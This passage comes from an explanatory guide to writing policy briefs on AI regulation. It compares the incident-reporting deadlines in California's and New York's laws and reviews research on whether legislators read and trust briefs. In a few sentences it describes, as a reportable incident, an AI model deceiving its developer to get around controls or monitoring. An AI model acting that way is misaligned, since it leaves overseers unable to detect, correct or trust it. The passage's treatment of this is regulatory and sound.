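The figures come from a large state and also cover investigations and enforcement, so a smaller state might need less. A recommendation that passes the test gives legislators a definite proposal to vote for or attack, but it may still be unwise. Joint statements by many organisations are often vague, perhaps because the signatories can agree more easily on "capacity" than on $2 million.

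### Objections and sources

The best objection to answer is one that a well-informed opponent would recognise as their own. Official bill analyses are a good place to find opponents. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists eight organisations against the California bill, including the state Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet. Lavis and colleagues also suggest having at least one policymaker, one researcher and one other stakeholder review a draft. If that stakeholder comes from a company the law would bind, the author will hear the objection before the legislator does.

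Tessier recommends limiting references to 10 or 15 and linking to the fullest report. Lavis and colleagues recommend disclosing who paid for the brief and any conflicts of interest, which matters because companies and campaign groups fund much of the writing on AI risk.

A claim about a law should cite the text in force, because even an official document can mislead. Legislators amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025 so that developers would report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Senate analysis describes this change correctly, but it also reproduces a statement from the bill's author and a letter from supporters, both of which still name the Attorney General. Anyone who quoted either one would name the wrong agency.

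New York's RAISE Act changed after the governor signed it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) dates the first signature to 19 December 2025. On 6 January, legislators introduced an amendment that repealed and replaced the act's main text. A brief based on the December version would now be out of date.

### An example: how soon should developers report AI incidents?

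Suppose a state senator is considering a bill that would require AI developers to report serious incidents. California and New York have both passed such a law, with very different deadlines. For the text of New York's law, the comparison below uses the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). For California's, it uses AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a Georgetown University database.

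| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal deadline** | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | 15 days |
| **What starts the clock** | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | The developer discovers the incident |
| **If death or serious injury is imminent** | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Later corrections** | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Who receives reports** | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Office of Emergency Services |
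| **First annual summary of incidents** | Due from January 2028 | Due from January 2027 |

Both laws apply to developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so most companies that sell AI products would have nothing to report. Both laws define the same four types of "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The second is theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and the third is loss of control over a model, but these count only if someone dies or is injured. The fourth is the only type that can occur before anyone has come to harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

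The brief below is for an imaginary state. It illustrates the form and is not advice on what a state should do.

> **Require AI developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours**
>
> **Recommendation.** The legislature should make developers of the most powerful AI models report serious incidents within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2028.
>
> **Problem.** If an AI model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, people outside the company might not find out, and the state would be unable to respond.
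>
> **Evidence.** New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. California allows 15 days. Both require notice within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Nobody knows yet which deadline works better. California's first annual summary is due from January 2027.
>
> **Options.** A 72-hour deadline brings earlier but less complete reports than a 15-day deadline. Waiting for California's summary costs nothing now but leaves the state without a reporting rule in the meantime.
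>
> **Action.** By March 2027, the technology committee should add New York's reporting rules to its bill and name the emergency management agency to receive reports. Large developers would pay the running costs. California expected a broader scheme to cost about $2 million a year.
>
> **Objection.** Three days may be too soon to know what happened. But the 72 hours start only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, and the first report can be short and corrected later.
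>
> **Sources.** New York General Business Law, sections 1422 and 1428. California Business and Professions Code, section 22757.13. California Assembly Appropriations Committee, analysis of SB 53, 20 August 2025. Checked 5 December 2026.

The idea of charging developers comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which divides the new office's running costs among large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The $2 million is the Department of Justice's estimate, and it is only a rough guide because the Senate analysis repeated it unchanged after the reporting job had moved to a different agency. A longer brief could also mention that California has a working system to copy. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports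 confidentially.

The strongest objection to 72 hours in particular is about timing, but the statute's terms meet most of it. On New York's form, a developer has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. This reply is weaker when the incident is a deception, because a developer may need weeks to work out whether the model's behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. The 72 hours would not start until the facts supported a reasonable belief that it had, though a company could not delay the deadline by putting off a formal decision.

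A different objection applies to any state law on the subject. Pozza and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Wiley, point out that New York has added another distinct state standard while the Trump administration is pressing for a single federal law. Copying New York's wording would limit the extra work for developers. New York and California ask for the same four items, a developer that reports within 72 hours will normally have met California's deadline too, and both states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. This doesn't settle whether states should regulate AI developers at all, and a senator whose colleagues care about that question would need a brief that answered it first.

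### Stating uncertainty briefly

Authors get conflicting advice on uncertainty as well. Lavis and colleagues want it stated for every option, partly so that officials know what to monitor if they choose that option. Tessier cites studies in which policymakers did not welcome heavily qualified accounts or recommendations based on mixed results. A reasonable compromise is to qualify only the claims the decision depends on, with one sentence for each.

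A range is often more honest than a single figure. The Appropriations Committee wrote "likely in the low millions of dollars annually", which was about as much as anyone knew. "$2,000,000 a year" would have looked like an audited figure. It also helps to give the range's source, such as one department's forecast for a broader law.

Words such as "likely" are riskier, because readers don't agree on what they mean. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines each of its terms numerically, so "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what probabilities sentences from the panel's reports conveyed. On average, the participants' answers were closer to 50 per cent than the scientists had intended, so strong findings seemed weaker than they were.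 Answers were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (more than 90 per cent)". Officials may do better than these participants, who were members of the public, but adding the numbers takes only a few words.

An author often has no sound basis for putting a percentage on a claim about AI risk, and inventing one would be worse than leaving it out. The author can describe the evidence instead: "One laboratory has seen this in one model, and nobody has repeated the test."

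A brief needs to treat expert disagreement about extreme risks separately, because missing data is only part of the cause. Tessier distinguishes uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from ambiguity, which comes from people interpreting the same problem differently. The dispute over whether AI could cause human extinction involves both. Averaging the experts' estimates can make this dispute look like a consensus. If five experts put the chance at 0.1 per cent and five put it at 20 per cent, the average is about 10 per cent, a figure that none of them believes. The phrase "experts warn" leaves out the sceptics, and "experts are divided" suggests an even split that the brief's author may have no evidence for.

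A brief is more useful if it describes the positions, explains why the dispute continues and identifies any steps worth taking whichever side is right. The senator's brief might read, "Some researchers think AI could cause human extinction, and others find this implausible. Tests on today's models cannot settle the matter. Incident reports would help show whether models deceive their developers in real use." The author still faces the evidence dilemma, but the reader can see the basis for the author's choice.

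### Why figures need dates

Figures about what AI can do go out of date unusually fast. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) produce work at least as good as a professional's on real freelance projects. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

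A legislator might have read in a brief from early 2026 that "AI can do only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects". By the end of that year, the correct figure was sixteen times as high, and the old one no longer supported any argument based on it, such as that a retraining fund could wait. The sentence would have remained true if it had included a date: "In October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5 per cent of projects to a professional standard." The author should also name the model, because in Anthropic's comparison two other leading models scored about 21 per cent, half the score of the best one.

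If two dated figures are available, the author should give both, since the change between them usually matters more to a decision than either figure alone. The recommendation can also allow for change. For example, California's law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. That measure may not stay useful for long, so the law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year and recommend updates. The first review is due by 1 January 2027.

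### Can a tool score the proposals?

An author who has several bills to compare may want an automatic score. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scores an AI law or bill from 0 to 100 on five policy aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. The tool uses 31 weighted criteria. Within safety and security, for example, testing counts for 25 per cent of the score. Incident reporting, cybersecurity and human oversight count for 15 per cent each, and whistleblower protection, outside audits and protection from physical harm count for 10 per cent each.

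The tool cuts a document into overlapping passages of 200 words. A language model converts each passage, and the definition of each criterion, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The tool then measures how close each passage is to each criterion and keeps the best match in the document.

To develop the criteria, the team interviewed 24 experts and collected 91 laws and policies as examples of the five aims. The experts were mostly from the United States and came from the researchers' own contacts and referrals. They found the numerical weights too abstract to criticise, so the team set them using its own judgment, the interviews and an analysis of the texts. When the team ran the tool on the 91 documents, 73 scored highest on the aim they had been chosen to represent. The team then ran it on 883 other documents from AGORA, the database that holds the copy of California's law,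 and checked a sample of the results by hand.

The main finding was that AI laws have several aims at once, whatever their titles suggest. The EU's AI Act scored 61 on safety and security and 53 on national security. The team also gave the same criteria to six commercial language models, and several identified only the most obvious aim. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the EU's Digital Markets Act 100 for competition and 2.5 for industrial policy, whereas the tool gave it 50 and 39. Carvão and colleagues claim only that their scores follow the criteria more evenly, not that they are better.

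The finding is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. The 20 documents chosen to exemplify safety policy averaged 54.7 for national security and 53.3 for safety. Carvão and colleagues attribute this to real overlap, since both aims include cybersecurity. The similar scores could also mean that the tool has trouble telling the two aims apart. The team acknowledges that language models of this kind tend to push scores towards the middle of the range. If every score were middling, every law would appear to have several aims.

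The tool measures how much a text discusses a subject, not what the text would do about it, and for a brief this is the more serious limit. It cannot distinguish a provision that requires something from one that restricts it or grants an exemption. A bill to abolish incident reporting could score much like a bill to introduce it. New York and California would probably get nearly the same mark for incident reporting because their wording is so similar, although one deadline is five times as long as the other. One of the experts also worried that a long list of criteria might reward laws for intervening too much.

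Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) does judge quality. It grades SB 53 as "partial" on transparency and "absent" on data stewardship, because the law contains nothing on where training data comes from or who owns it. Legislators deliberately wrote a narrow transparency law, so the second grade reflects what the graders think such a law should cover. An author could use either set of criteria as a checklist of what a bill leaves out. The scores are less useful in a brief, since a senator who learned that a bill had 53 points for safety would still not know what it required anyone to do.

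## Do officials read the briefs they are sent?

Researchers at Georgetown University and a market research firm interviewed 292 US state officials between November 2000 and January 2001 about the health policy research they received. The officials estimated that they read 27 per cent of it in detail, skimmed 53 per cent and never read 35 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the interviewers asked for a separate estimate of each, according to KFF Health News' *State Officials Often Do Not Read Health Policy Research, Study Says* (2002).

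These figures are about 25 years old and rest on officials' guesses about their own habits. Lack of time also seems to have been only part of the problem, since the officials considered 49 per cent of the research irrelevant to their current work, and two thirds said relevant research should deal with current debates. A legislator with no AI bill to consider might well ignore even a one-page brief on incident reporting.

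A few years later, Felix and Miller surveyed the Arkansas legislature for *Sources of Information for Health Policy and Information Format Preferences* and heard back from 91 of its 135 members. Nearly half of those who answered the question about format chose one-page summaries as the most useful, and 17 per cent chose five-page reports. About half said that material was not useful if it was too long, dense or detailed. Felix and Miller warn that legislators may misremember which sources they use, or name the ones they feel they ought to listen to. That may help explain why constituents ranked first among sources in this survey.

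Officials seem to read far more of the documents that accompany a decision. In the Montana Legislature's *Fiscal Note Survey Results Summary*, 76 per cent of the legislators who responded said they always read the fiscal notes (official estimates of a bill's cost) that accompany bills under debate, and none said they never did. Some probably exaggerated, but it would take a lot of exaggeration to explain the gap between 76 and 27 per cent.

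Many lawmakers don't read the bills they vote on. Jones, who interviewed legislators, their staff and journalists in Congress, Westminster and the Scottish Parliament, found that busy lawmakers usually take cues on how to vote from other people, inside and outside the legislature. The people who give these cues may be better targets for a brief than the lawmakers who follow them.

Newer figures come from tracking emails instead of asking people about their habits. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, emailed US state legislators in March 2021 with a link to a one-page policy brief about child abuse and other harmful childhood experiences. The email reached 6,509 legislators; 18.7 per cent of their offices opened it and 3.2 per cent clicked through to the brief. The rates for a second email two weeks later were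 slightly lower, at 17.7 and 2.3 per cent.

The 3.2 per cent is the share of offices that opened one unrequested brief, while the older 27 per cent is the share of everything an official received, including material they had asked for or knew they needed. An author who emails a brief to strangers should therefore expect something closer to the lower figure.

An average can also hide a small group of regular readers. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* describes how a research team sent five science emails to about 3,000 state legislators in summer 2020 and found four distinct groups of recipients. An organisation that often sends briefs could use its own records in the same way to find out who opens them and write to those people directly.

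All the surveys and email figures come from US states, and they predate officials' growing use of AI tools to summarise what they receive.

### Are briefs valuable or nearly useless?

Survey results also differ on whether officials find briefs useful, and Beynon and colleagues describe two surveys with nearly opposite findings. The Overseas Development Institute, a London think tank, and the news organisation SciDev.Net interviewed policymakers in rich and poor countries for a 2008 report, and 79 per cent called policy briefs valuable communication tools. A 2011 survey across Africa, Latin America and Asia, done for the Think Tank Initiative, found briefs to be among the least useful forms of information for work on national policy.

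Both results could be true of the same people, because only the second question required officials to choose between kinds of information. An official who finds ten kinds valuable but ranks briefs last among them would count towards the 79 per cent in the first survey and against briefs in the second.

The first survey may also have encouraged people to agree. Beynon and colleagues report that critics objected to its leading questions. It is unclear from their account whether the 79 per cent includes the researchers who took part, and researchers write many of the briefs. The second survey asked about a more specific purpose, the respondents' own work on national policy.

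Respondents to the second survey preferred sources they could search themselves, such as statistical databases and online reports. They also rated events and advice from individual experts above briefs. But someone who finds a brief on a think tank's website while looking for help with a bill might consider it an online report. The low ranking may therefore reflect how officials usually receive briefs more than what the briefs contain.

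The ranking is probably the better guide for an author, because an official who reads a brief has less time to read anything else. It supports offering a conversation first and sending the brief afterwards. But neither survey measured what people did, and neither was about AI.

### How little research measures results

*Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers* (Ashcraft, Quinn and Brownson, 2020) reviews studies that examined how research reaches American officials, not just what officials prefer. The search covered work on social policy, such as health and education, from 1980 to 2019. Screening 5,225 titles and abstracts turned up only 27 studies that qualified. Eighteen used qualitative methods such as interviews and case studies, six were quantitative, and three combined the two.

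In these studies, researchers most often shared their work through printed material and personal contact, but this doesn't establish that either channel works better than the alternatives. Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that efforts to spread research succeed most when they start early, arrive at the right moment, have a champion inside government and take account of how decisions are made there. The advice is sensible, but most of the evidence for it comes from people explaining past successes, in which a champion may have helped the idea succeed or may have joined because it was already succeeding.

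Personal contact seems to matter in Congress. Hagedorn surveyed more than 500 current and former congressional staff and found that they sought information from lobbyists and trade associations more than from constituents. A staffer can phone a lobbyist with questions that an emailed brief leaves unanswered. Researchers have to vary a message at random to isolate its effect, and one team has done so with AI policy.

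### The experiment on AI policy

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, nearly all of them (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). Each email gave some information about AI and invited the office to a webinar for state legislators that December.

The researchers wrote six versions and assigned them at random. Two told a story, two offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and two served as the control, giving only the think tank's background and a link to its website. One version of each type framed AI as a matter of economic and technological competition, and the other framed it as a social and ethical issue. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethical one was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because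 of facial recognition software.

An office counted as engaged if it clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. The gap between the two was too small to conclude that stories work better. The frames also performed about equally well, and this was true in both parties.

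Schiff and Schiff found this surprising because so much effort in AI policy goes into supplying governments with expertise. Other trials suggest that stories get attention. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about drug and alcohol problems. In the first two, legislators' offices clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender mentioned their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it.

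The 28 and 34 per cent are relative increases, and Schiff and Schiff's published summaries do not include the rates behind them. If 3 per cent of control offices engaged, which would be close to the click rate for the child abuse brief, a 34 per cent increase would raise that to about 4 per cent. With the offices split evenly between stories, expert information and the control, that would mean roughly 25 more engaged offices in a group of 2,400. If 10 per cent of control offices engaged, the same relative increase would add about 80. Either result would justify rewriting an email, but the great majority of offices would still not have engaged.

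Some of the increase over the control may have come from offering any material about AI at all. Offices that received a story or expert information had something specific about AI to click on, while the control group was offered a website about an organisation. This doesn't affect the comparison between stories and expert information, which is more useful for someone deciding how to begin an email.

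### What a click leaves out

A click shows only that someone in an office opened a link. The person could have been an intern or the legislator, and may have closed the page after five seconds. Attending a webinar takes more commitment, but the headline figures combine it with clicks. The experiment did not measure whether anyone understood the material, changed their mind or voted differently. Researchers have tested effects on opinions in separate trials that asked people to read a brief.

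The emails also only invited officials to learn about AI, which is easier to agree to than the request for support that a brief usually contains. An office that would click on the story of a wrongful arrest might not open a brief calling for a ban on police use of facial recognition, especially if the legislator had already opposed one.

A survey sent to the same legislators soon afterwards suggests that interest falls quickly when the request is larger. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 to ask for their views on AI policy. Just under 2 per cent took part (129 offices), which the researchers call a typical response rate. Filling in a survey and reading a brief are different tasks, but both require an official to give several minutes to a stranger.

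### AI politics since 2021

The experiment took place about a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few legislators had reason to hold a firm view on AI. State legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI bills from 2019 to 2022. Future Caucus (2025), an organisation for young lawmakers, counts 487 AI-related bills in the United States in 2024. The sources may have counted bills differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

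This growth could make officials more or less likely to read briefs. A legislator with an AI bill in committee has a better reason to open a brief about it, and the officials of 2001 said they wanted relevance. But more organisations now write about AI, so each brief has more competition. Schiff and Schiff also found that legislators in states without AI laws were significantly more likely to engage, and that group has shrunk as states have passed such laws.

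The result about party is the most likely to have changed. Jacobson and colleagues studied AI legislation in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois and found that early laws often had support from both parties. Hardly anyone had yet defined AI as a left-wing or right-wing issue, and legislators deferred to academics and other experts they saw as neutral. Since 2022, according to the researchers, AI has become linked to subjects on which the parties already disagree. Lobbying has become more coordinated, and debates have moved from study groups to binding rules.

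In 2021, an email about AI and civil rights did as well with Republicans as with Democrats. Today a Republican office might recognise that email as part of a Democratic campaign and delete it, and a Democratic office might delete an email about beating China because it recognises a Republican one. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, so these are guesses. An organisation with a large mailing list could test them cheaply by sending two versions of the same email.

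### When economic evidence helps with one party

The trial on child abuse, run the same year, did find a difference between the parties. Purtle and colleagues tested whether legislators pay more attention to a brief when it contains figures for their own state and estimates of what the problem costs. They randomly assigned each of the 50 states to one of three versions. The first had state figures and the cost of abuse to the state's public services, the second had state figures without costs, and the third had only national figures. The subject line, email and brief all differed by version.

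The researchers used an invisible image in each email to detect when someone opened it. The table gives the results for the first email. The Democratic figure for state data alone is calculated from the other figures.

| Version | Opened the email | Democrats | Republicans | Clicked on the brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State data and costs** | 22.8% | 28.4% | 17.4% | 3.3% |
| **State data only** | 14.9% | about 19% | 11.3% | 3.2% |
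| **National data only** | 18.5% | 19.3% | 17.8% | 2.9% |

Economic evidence made Democrats more likely to open the email than national data did, but it made no difference among Republicans. Republicans were less likely to open an email with state data but no costs than one with national data, and the researchers had no explanation for this.

These results contradict an earlier survey, in which legislators described local data and economic evidence as extremely important, Republicans more so than Democrats. A brief writer who trusted that survey would have lost readers by putting state figures in the subject line for Republican offices.

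The brief cannot have caused these differences, because recipients had not seen it when they decided whether to open the email. They could see only the sender and the subject line, and only the subject line varied. Once an email was open, the version had no detectable effect on whether recipients clicked on the brief. It also had no detectable effect on requests for advice, which only 16 offices made after the first email.

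Recipients clicked on the brief only about once for every six emails they opened, so an author who writes "please see the attached brief" loses most of the people who open the email. It would be better to put the recommendation and its main reason in the email itself. A senator's assistant who never opens the attachment would still know that the author wants developers to report AI incidents within 72 hours.

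Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each version so that legislators could not share different versions with colleagues. Because legislators in the same state tended to behave alike, the trial was in some ways a comparison of 50 states, and its evidence is weaker than a sample of 6,509 suggests. When the researchers accounted for this, the overall effect of economic evidence on opening rates was no longer statistically significant. The trial could have reliably detected only an effect that made the odds of opening more than six times as high.

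The tracking can also record an opened email as unopened, because some email systems block the hidden image. Purtle and colleagues argue that random assignment should spread such errors evenly across the three versions. But if a legislature's email system blocked the image for all its members, every email sent to them would be recorded as unopened, and with only 50 states, a few such cases could shift the results.

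Another party difference is better supported. Whichever version they received, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to open the email, and about twice as likely to click on the brief (4.5 per cent against 2.1 per cent for the first email). The gaps remained after the researchers allowed for differences between states. Part of the reason may be that all the emails came from a university researcher. According to Drexel University's *Three-Quarters of U.S. Lawmakers Don't Look to University Scientists*, 34 per cent of Democratic legislators named universities as a primary source of research on mental health and addiction, compared with about a quarter of all legislators.

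The subject of the emails could also explain why this trial found a party difference and the AI experiment did not. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to sponsor and vote for bills on harmful childhood experiences, so many of them already cared about what the email discussed. AI had no such partisan history in 2021. If it is now becoming a partisan issue, the child abuse trial may be a better guide than the AI experiment to how legislators would respond to a brief on AI today.

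### Why well-staffed legislatures engage more

Schiff and Schiff found that well-resourced state legislatures engaged much more with the study's emails. Some state legislatures meet for only about a month a year, while others sit for much longer and have many full-time staff. Political scientists call the second kind more "professional", meaning that they have more resources.

Staffing is the most likely explanation. A full-time assistant who covers technology can open an email about AI and decide whether the legislator needs to know about it. In a part-time legislature, the same email may go straight to a member who is at another job. A legislature that sits for one month a year was also probably not in session when the experiment's emails arrived, which would have made this worse.

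However, the researchers could not assign staff to legislatures at random, so something other than staffing could explain the difference. States with well-funded legislatures tend to be large, and some have big technology industries. Their legislators may already have been more interested in AI.

Whatever the cause, emailing every legislator equally would widen the gap between states, because offices with experts would learn more while those with no one to ask would mostly miss the message. Schiff and Schiff recognise this as a dilemma, since the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most.

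*The Demand for and Supply of Technical Information and Analysis*, an article on technical advice in state legislatures, reports that less professional legislatures, which tend to have fewer staff, rely more on outside sources, which legislators usually see as biased. These legislatures could rely more on outside sources and still leave briefs unread if those sources are mostly people. A member without an assistant may not read a think tank's email but will still talk to a lobbyist in the corridor, and on AI that lobbyist may well work for a company the bill would regulate.

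An author can make reading easier for these members by keeping the request short enough to fit on a phone screen and sending it while the legislature is sitting and the bill can still be amended. Sending the brief to the legislature's own central staff, if it has any, may also help. Arkansas legislators rated reports from legislative staff as the most useful documents they received, at 3.52 out of 5, and scholarly journal articles as the least useful, at 2.41. A brief that a central researcher finds helpful could reach more members than a hundred emails to individual members.

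Meetings are another option, though they reach far fewer people. Patel (2025), in *Shaping the Future of AI*, describes a two-day workshop in Sacramento where nearly 30 legislators from western states heard from AI experts and worked through case studies. They spent far longer on the subject than anyone would spend on a brief. But the country has more than 7,000 state legislators, and those who can spare two days may not be the ones with the least help.

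Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP) has set up a more permanent forum, described in *The State AI Policy Forum*, where state legislators can learn about AI and discuss it with academics. The forum avoids advocating particular policies, so a brief that demands a vote on a bill would be out of place there, but a neutral comparison of reporting deadlines could be useful to a legislator who has no staff to prepare one.

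## Whose briefs do officials trust?

Officials usually see who wrote a brief before they read its argument. The source effect is the difference made by who delivers a message when its content stays the same. Researchers measure it by putting different names on the same text or sending different people to deliver the same facts. They have done this with civil servants, mayors and state legislators, but apparently not yet with a brief on AI.

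### The same text under another name

Carey Doberstein, a Canadian political scientist, ran a trial with policy staff in the government of British Columbia. As he explains in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, the staff rated the credibility of excerpts from real research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a tax arrangement for couples. Half saw the excerpts with their true authors, while the other half saw the same excerpts with the authors' names switched.

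A paper by the Fraser Institute, a right-wing think tank, got the lowest rating of the minimum-wage texts when it appeared under the institute's name. When readers thought University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300 per cent. When a paper by Toronto economists appeared under the name of a left-wing think tank, the odds fell by 68 per cent. If half of readers would have called a text credible, the first change would raise that share to about 80 per cent and the second would cut it to about 24 per cent.

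Overall, the staff trusted academics most, then think tanks, then advocacy groups such as business federations and unions. Doberstein got similar results in three other provinces, according to UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016). He thinks officials are sensible to be wary of organisations whose findings always match their politics, but may be giving academics "a free pass", since academics have biases too and sometimes leave inconvenient results unpublished.

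In their trial in French-speaking Africa, Fillol and colleagues showed readers a brief about containing epidemics under the name of a donor, a university or an international organisation, which was either African or from Europe or North America. Neither the type of organisation nor its location made a significant difference overall. Differences appeared only when the researchers looked at each type separately. Readers rated the brief's quality 4.2 out of 5 under the European or North American university's name and 3.6 under the African university's, and said they were less likely to act on the African version. With donors, readers preferred the African version once the researchers had adjusted for differences between readers.

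These results are fragile. The trial had 233 participants in seven groups, so a handful of harsh or generous readers could move a group's average. Most were project managers, researchers and health workers whom the team had reached through its own contacts. Fillol and colleagues suggest that readers distrust foreign donors and look down on African universities that governments have left short of money. If so, readers were judging the reputation of a particular institution more than its type. (The trial by Beynon and colleagues points the same way for individuals, since readers were more willing to share a brief that carried a named authority's opinion.)

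### When the sender shares the reader's politics

A much larger trial in Spain measured what officials did, whereas those two measured opinions about a text. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024) chose a recommendation with no obvious political slant. Earlier research had found that small improvements to a town's Wikipedia page, such as adding photographs or details of local festivals, increased overnight stays by 9 per cent. The team told Spanish local governments about this finding and then watched their Wikipedia pages for seven months.

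The experiment randomly divided the 5,678 municipalities into six groups of about 950. Three groups received a policy brief with the same text, but each group's brief came from a different source: a think tank on the same side of politics as the local government, a think tank on the opposite side, or a professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), whose politics Spanish mayors would be unlikely to know. Two other groups received a newspaper article instead, and the last group received nothing.

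| What the municipality received | Share that made a recommended change |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 2.6% |
| **Brief from a think tank on its own side** | 4.2% |
| **Brief from the LSE professor** | 3.5% |
| **Brief from a think tank on the other side** | 2.7% |

A brief from a friendly think tank raised the rate by about two thirds, while one from an opposing think tank did not detectably raise it. The newspaper articles followed the same pattern. The LSE result fell in between, but the trial was too small to distinguish it from the results for a friendly think tank's brief or no brief.

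The effect was small in absolute terms. The friendly brief probably led about 16 more municipalities out of 950 to act, even though the recommendation cost almost nothing to follow. Before releasing the results, the team asked 84 researchers to predict them. On average, they expected 34 per cent of municipalities with a friendly sender to make the changes, which was about eight times too high.

Officials clicked through to a brief from an opposing think tank as often as to one from a friendly think tank. Every email came from the same neutral tourism institute, and officials saw which think tank was involved only after opening it. In a separate survey experiment, 1,600 local politicians learned of research showing that an attractive policy did harm. They changed their minds less when they heard this from an opposing think tank than when they heard it from a friendly or neutral source, which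 were equally persuasive. An organisation that tracks only clicks could therefore conclude that both parties were receptive when one was less persuaded.

Improving a Wikipedia page also has no opponents, whereas some of the people who would bear the costs of an AI law employ lobbyists. A mayor who distrusts the other side's think tank on tourism would presumably distrust it at least as much on a subject the parties disagree about, though the trial did not test this.

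### A staffer and an advocate with the same facts

Legislators hear from people as well as organisations, and some of those people are legislative staff. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, reports a trial in a southern US state whose legislature has a veterans' caucus, a group of members interested in veterans' issues. A caucus staff member briefed legislators one at a time on randomly chosen veterans' bills. Legislators were 60 per cent more likely to cosponsor a bill (publicly add their name to it) if they had been briefed on it.

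The 60 per cent increase from the briefings amounted to about five percentage points, because nearly 10 per cent of members in this legislature typically cosponsored a veterans' bill. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer said that each legislator got a one-page report on each of four bills and about 15 minutes of discussion, and that it took about 20 conversations to win one more cosponsor.

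The legislators do seem to have listened to the content. When the staffer pointed out a drafting flaw in one bill, the legislators who heard about it became less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. If the meetings had worked only by flattering legislators with attention, support for that bill should have risen too. But the briefings also widened disagreement, because they persuaded only legislators who were already inclined to support a bill.

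That trial had only one kind of messenger, but a 2016 trial in the same legislature had two. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) randomly assigned 81 of the 99 members of the lower house to the caucus staffer, a citizen advocate or neither. The staffer and the advocate gave the same information, face to face, on four of sixteen veterans' bills. The advocate was already familiar to members. He was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who attended caucus meetings and had interviewed members on his own television show.

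Legislators cosponsored 16.3 per cent of the bills on which they had received no briefing, 13.5 per cent after a briefing from the advocate, and 26.7 per cent after one from the staffer. The same facts appear to have increased cosponsorship only when an insider rather than an advocate presented them.

Most of the staffer's advantage disappears after accounting for which bills he presented. By chance, he gave a disproportionate share of the briefings on two bills that were already popular. For example, if 40 per cent of legislators would cosponsor a popular bill without any briefing, and 10 per cent an obscure one, a staffer who presented the popular bill more often would have a higher average even if nobody listened to him. Camp and colleagues therefore compared legislators who had received a briefing on a bill with colleagues who had received none on the same bill. The staffer's effect fell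 from over ten percentage points to 4.0, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a two-point loss to a ten-point gain.

The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the information as influential when it comes from a staffer. The 2016 trial alone does not show that, and it certainly doesn't show that the staffer did better than the advocate, whose adjusted effect was a loss of 1.2 points. The evidence for the staffer is stronger when both years are included. In the *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (Zelizer, 2018), which combines the two trials for members who shared an office, the staffer's briefings added 5.3 points with a standard error of 1.9, a result unlikely to be due to chance.

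Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he had given the briefings himself, as an unpaid intern for the caucus, and Camp and colleagues say the staffer in the 2016 trial was the same one as the year before. So the comparison was between one researcher, who had designed the study, and one veteran. Legislators may have trusted the staffer's position, or Zelizer may have been better at explaining bills. Separating these two explanations would require a trial with several staffers and several advocates.

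Still, the result fits what legislators say about themselves, including the Arkansas members who rated staff reports above every other document. In Congress, the nearest equivalent to Zelizer's staffer is probably the Congressional Research Service, which works for members and makes no policy recommendations. An outside author whose findings appear in one of its reports gains some of its credibility.

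### Reports that lobbyists sent by email and post

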